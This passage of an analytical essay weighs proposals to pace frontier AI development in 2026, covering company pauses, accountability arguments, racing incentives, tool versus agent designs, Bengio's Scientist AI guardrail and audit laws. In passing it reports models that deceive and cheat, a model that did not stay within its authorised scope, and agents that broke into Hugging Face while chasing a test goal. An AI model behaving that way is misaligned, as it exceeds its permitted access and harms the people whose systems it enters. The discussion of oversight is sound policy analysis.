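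Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR have had employee-like access since mid-October. But neither company stopped selling new models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public.

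Amodei (2026) also outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks such waits are too short.

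As a rough illustration, suppose a laboratory produces a model every 90 days and each one depends entirely on help from the last. A 14-day wait would cut the number of models a year by 13%, a 60-day wait by 40%, and a 90-day wait by half. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers and older models would keep working during the wait. So Anthropic's present wait gives people time to examine a model but hardly slows development.

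### Whether laboratories put capability first

People who accuse the laboratories of capability-first development have good evidence in Anthropic's change of policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

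The change makes sense in that a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. But the new promise stops applying when a rival is close behind, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic's lobbying supports the same conclusion. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called Amodei's November essay "very good". According to Common Dreams, he then pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

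There is also evidence on the other side. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate but still credits Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google with risk reports that often embarrass the companies themselves. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic delayed its pretraining even though its February policy seems to have allowed it to continue. It must also have been looking for problems in its internal systems, since Punto Informatico reports that it has found more than 18,000 so far.

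"Capability-first" is therefore a fair description of the order of events, but a poor one of what the people involved care about. The companies build a model, test it, and then decide how widely to release it. At OpenAI, thousands of agents were at work before anyone had settled who could stop a test. The provenance argument is about this order, so good intentions don't answer it. The companies also chose the delays themselves, and can end them without explaining why to anyone.

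Mowshowitz says that even the embedded evaluators have had less access than Amodei's phrase suggested, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

### The case for accountability first

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, argued for putting accountability first a year before the autumn's essays. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking a hypothetical superintelligence above everything else. Their best point is that a company can pay for research on a future machine without changing anything it sells today, whereas a duty to explain refused loans costs it money at once. They note that the funder Open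 Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment.

Loi and colleagues also argue that neglecting present harms could make a later catastrophe more likely. If companies and governments violate people's rights with impunity, democratic institutions weaken, and countries then lack the means to cooperate against a worse danger. They admit that only empirical research could show whether longtermists underrate this path to catastrophe, but it is at least as plausible as many scenarios about rogue machines.

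Loi and colleagues' objection to the arithmetic is weaker. They object to multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, which makes any present concern look trivial. But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on counting future people. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues would rightly reply that the 1% is somebody's opinion, but giving the danger no weight also requires an opinion.

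In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it reveals little about how legislators spend their time or funders their money, where AlgorithmWatch expects the damage.

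The cases support AlgorithmWatch in another way. When Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying for her nursing care in 2019, the software behind the estimate was primitive by today's standards, so slowing AI development at Anthropic or OpenAI would not help a patient in her position.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* offers an explanation of why such cases keep happening. Producing one more AI decision costs almost nothing, but answering for it takes someone's attention, authority and evidence. As use grows, a human reviewer stays formally in charge but loses the practical ability to review. The essay's example is the insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches.

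The essay uses "accountability elasticity", a term adapted from economics, for how much an institution's ability to explain, intervene and correct grows with its use of AI. Suppose a bank goes from 1,000 automated loan decisions a month to 100,000 and increases its reviewing staff from two to 20. Decisions have grown a hundredfold but the reviewing staff only tenfold, so reviewers have 90% less time for each decision.

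This overstates the problem if the system also gets better, because the bank mainly needs to review mistakes and disputes. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, wrong decisions still rise from 20 a month to 100, but that is a fivefold increase and the bank has ten times the staff. More capability can therefore shrink the lag, provided the bank hires the reviewers and applicants can reach them. The essay is right that this doesn't happen automatically, since the vendor supplies only the better model and someone at the bank has to decide to pay for the rest.

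### The case for going ahead

Developers answer that delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also argues that capable models make safety research possible. He thought the first calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because studying the dangers of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study those behaviors.

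That argument supports having capable models to study, but not making stronger ones before anyone has finished studying the current ones. Amodei now draws much the same conclusion, since he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The other argument is that rivals would not wait. In June, Anthropic said it would back a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that month that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both positions are reasonable, but together they leave nobody obliged to slow down.

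How strong the argument is depends on what a company gains by racing. Suppose it values the possible outcomes like this, in arbitrary units:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival goes slowly, going slowly is better when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two-thirds. In this case evaluators could be enough, because they let each company see what the other is doing. But if racing while the rival goes slowly is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better however much the company trusts its rival. A legal penalty worth 3 for racing would then make going slowly better whatever the rival does. So the existence of rivals is at least as much a reason for a law with penalties as a reason to hurry.

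Some people deny that there is any reason to slow down. Noahpinion breaks the case for slowing down into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building a way to slow down is a good response. Each claim needs its own defence. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl dismisses talk of self-improving AI as a "hype train". AI now writes a large share of code, but another critic says this shows only that it is helpful.

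Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as normal technology, have the most developed version of this view. They distinguish inventing a capability from putting it to use, and they think adoption is slow enough for regulators, insurers and courts to adapt. They would rather make society resilient, with defences that work whichever model an attacker has, than restrict capability. They also doubt that caution always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, pointing out that self-driving car companies with poor safety records, such as Uber and Cruise, dropped out.

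Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the nurse's bank and Walter's insurer well, because the harm came from how each organisation used software. It is a poor fit for the summer of 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, so slow adoption protected nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Hugging Face recovered with ordinary security work. That is true, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not to cause damage.

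### Building tools instead of agents

Another answer is to design AI to be just a tool. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He distinguished an agent, which calculates which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out, from a tool, which does the same calculation but then shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route better than most people can but leaves the driving to them.

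The proposal would make responsibility much easier to assign, because a person chooses every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, replied that the person may not understand what they are choosing. A long plan for curing a disease could contain a step whose consequences no reader notices. The programmer who approves 140 commands in an afternoon has the same problem on a smaller scale.

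Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) raises a different objection, that agents will outperform tools. One reason is that human checks slow the work down. If a system can take a step every five seconds and a person needs a minute to check each one, the work takes 13 times as long, and a competitor who skips the checks will win the business.

Gwern's other reason is that a system becomes more intelligent when it can choose its actions, including what to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think. Suppose a system must find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000°C, at which a part fails. If it chooses the temperature for each test, it can halve the remaining range each time and get within one degree in about ten tests. If the temperatures are random, it needs roughly 2,000.

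Gwern's prediction has mostly come true. Companies now sell agents for coding, browsing and office work, and they train them with rewards for finishing tasks. But he was predicting what a competitive market would produce, and a law can change what is profitable. A rule that kept agents out of some kinds of work would face the same difficulty as a rule about pace, because each company would want to know that the others were obeying it.

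The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the intelligence and leave out the goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

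Averaging across theories matters for safety. For example, a Scientist AI might have to estimate the chance that an agent would do harm by deleting a folder. There is a 90% chance that the folder is a test copy, in which case deletion has a 1% chance of doing harm, and a 10% chance that it holds customers' files, in which case the chance of harm is 95%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 10.4%. A system that used only the most likely theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated risk is too high.

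The estimates would have to be extremely accurate. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes 365,000 a year, so to keep the yearly chance of serious harm below 1%, the average risk per action must stay under about one in 36 million. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to carry out the paper's research plan. Gwern's objection also applies to part of that plan, since a Scientist AI that can't choose its own experiments will learn more slowly than one that can. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail, though, would only have to judge the agent's plans, and a company could keep selling the agent.

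### What it would cost to require records first

The provenance argument also depends on governments being able to require records and duties before further capability without giving up too much. Many of the records in these cases, such as model versions, source dates and contact addresses for agents' operators, take little effort to keep. Developers can keep them while still training models, so governments have no reason to wait for a slowdown before requiring them. Records and capability can often advance together, which weakens the case for putting one strictly before the other.

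At the other extreme, a rule could require developers to trace every sentence of their training text to its owner before going further. Nobody can do this for such a vast body of text, so the rule would amount to a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar openly want something similar. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

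The hard cases are in between, where a duty means real delay. Suppose, for illustration, that more capable AI will eventually save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about 115,000 deaths that the AI would have prevented. The delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by one in 70,000. Loi and colleagues would distrust this calculation, and both numbers are certainly guesses. But it shows why people who fear catastrophe accept delays that would be hard to justify if wrong loan decisions were the only harm.

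If hospitals take years to adopt existing AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies, a six-week delay in frontier development would lead to far fewer than 115,000 deaths. People who share their view see the least need for a pause, but they have reason to think one would do little harm.

The same duty also burdens small companies more than large ones. A duty that costs $3 million a year is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company that sells $40 billion worth of AI, but 60% for a start-up with $5 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly insisted that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This approach suits catastrophic risks, which come mainly from the largest models, but it would exempt many vendors of lending or insurance software. Those vendors still need lighter duties, such as version logs and a route for appeals.

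If duties increase with capability, somebody has to measure capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if four words had been equally likely each time.

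According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A limit on capability would therefore depend on provenance too, since a regulator would need to know which model a laboratory tested and what text and software it used.

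### An audit law and a voluntary accord

The United States has tried both voluntary and compulsory checks on AI companies. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois has instead passed a law that requires independent audits of the developers it covers.

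The accord has the advantages of reach and speed. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and a president can obtain signatures far faster than a legislature can pass a law. The accord might be enough if each company would go slowly when it could trust the others to do the same. But a company that gains by racing can sign the accord and later ignore it. An audit law is much closer to accountability because it lets a state act against a developer that refuses to comply.

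Compulsory audits can still be a formality. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk reports and who would decide whether they were good enough, and he expects that a company that wanted to game them would succeed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a stronger objection. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue acting dangerously with official endorsement.

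This objection is strong against audits that certify a model as safe, but weaker against audits that check whether a company does what it claims. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, calls this checking "at the level of nuts and bolts". An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 might have exposed the problem without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, just by asking who had the authority to stop a test and what would make them use it.

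Neither arrangement provides compensation for people who are harmed. Amodei wants new rules to preserve existing liability, so that companies still pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. An audit would help victims most if a court could later order the company to hand over the findings.

Congress could change all of this. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which departs from the draft his company supported in October. Punto Informatico thinks a federal law on AI development may be more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it.
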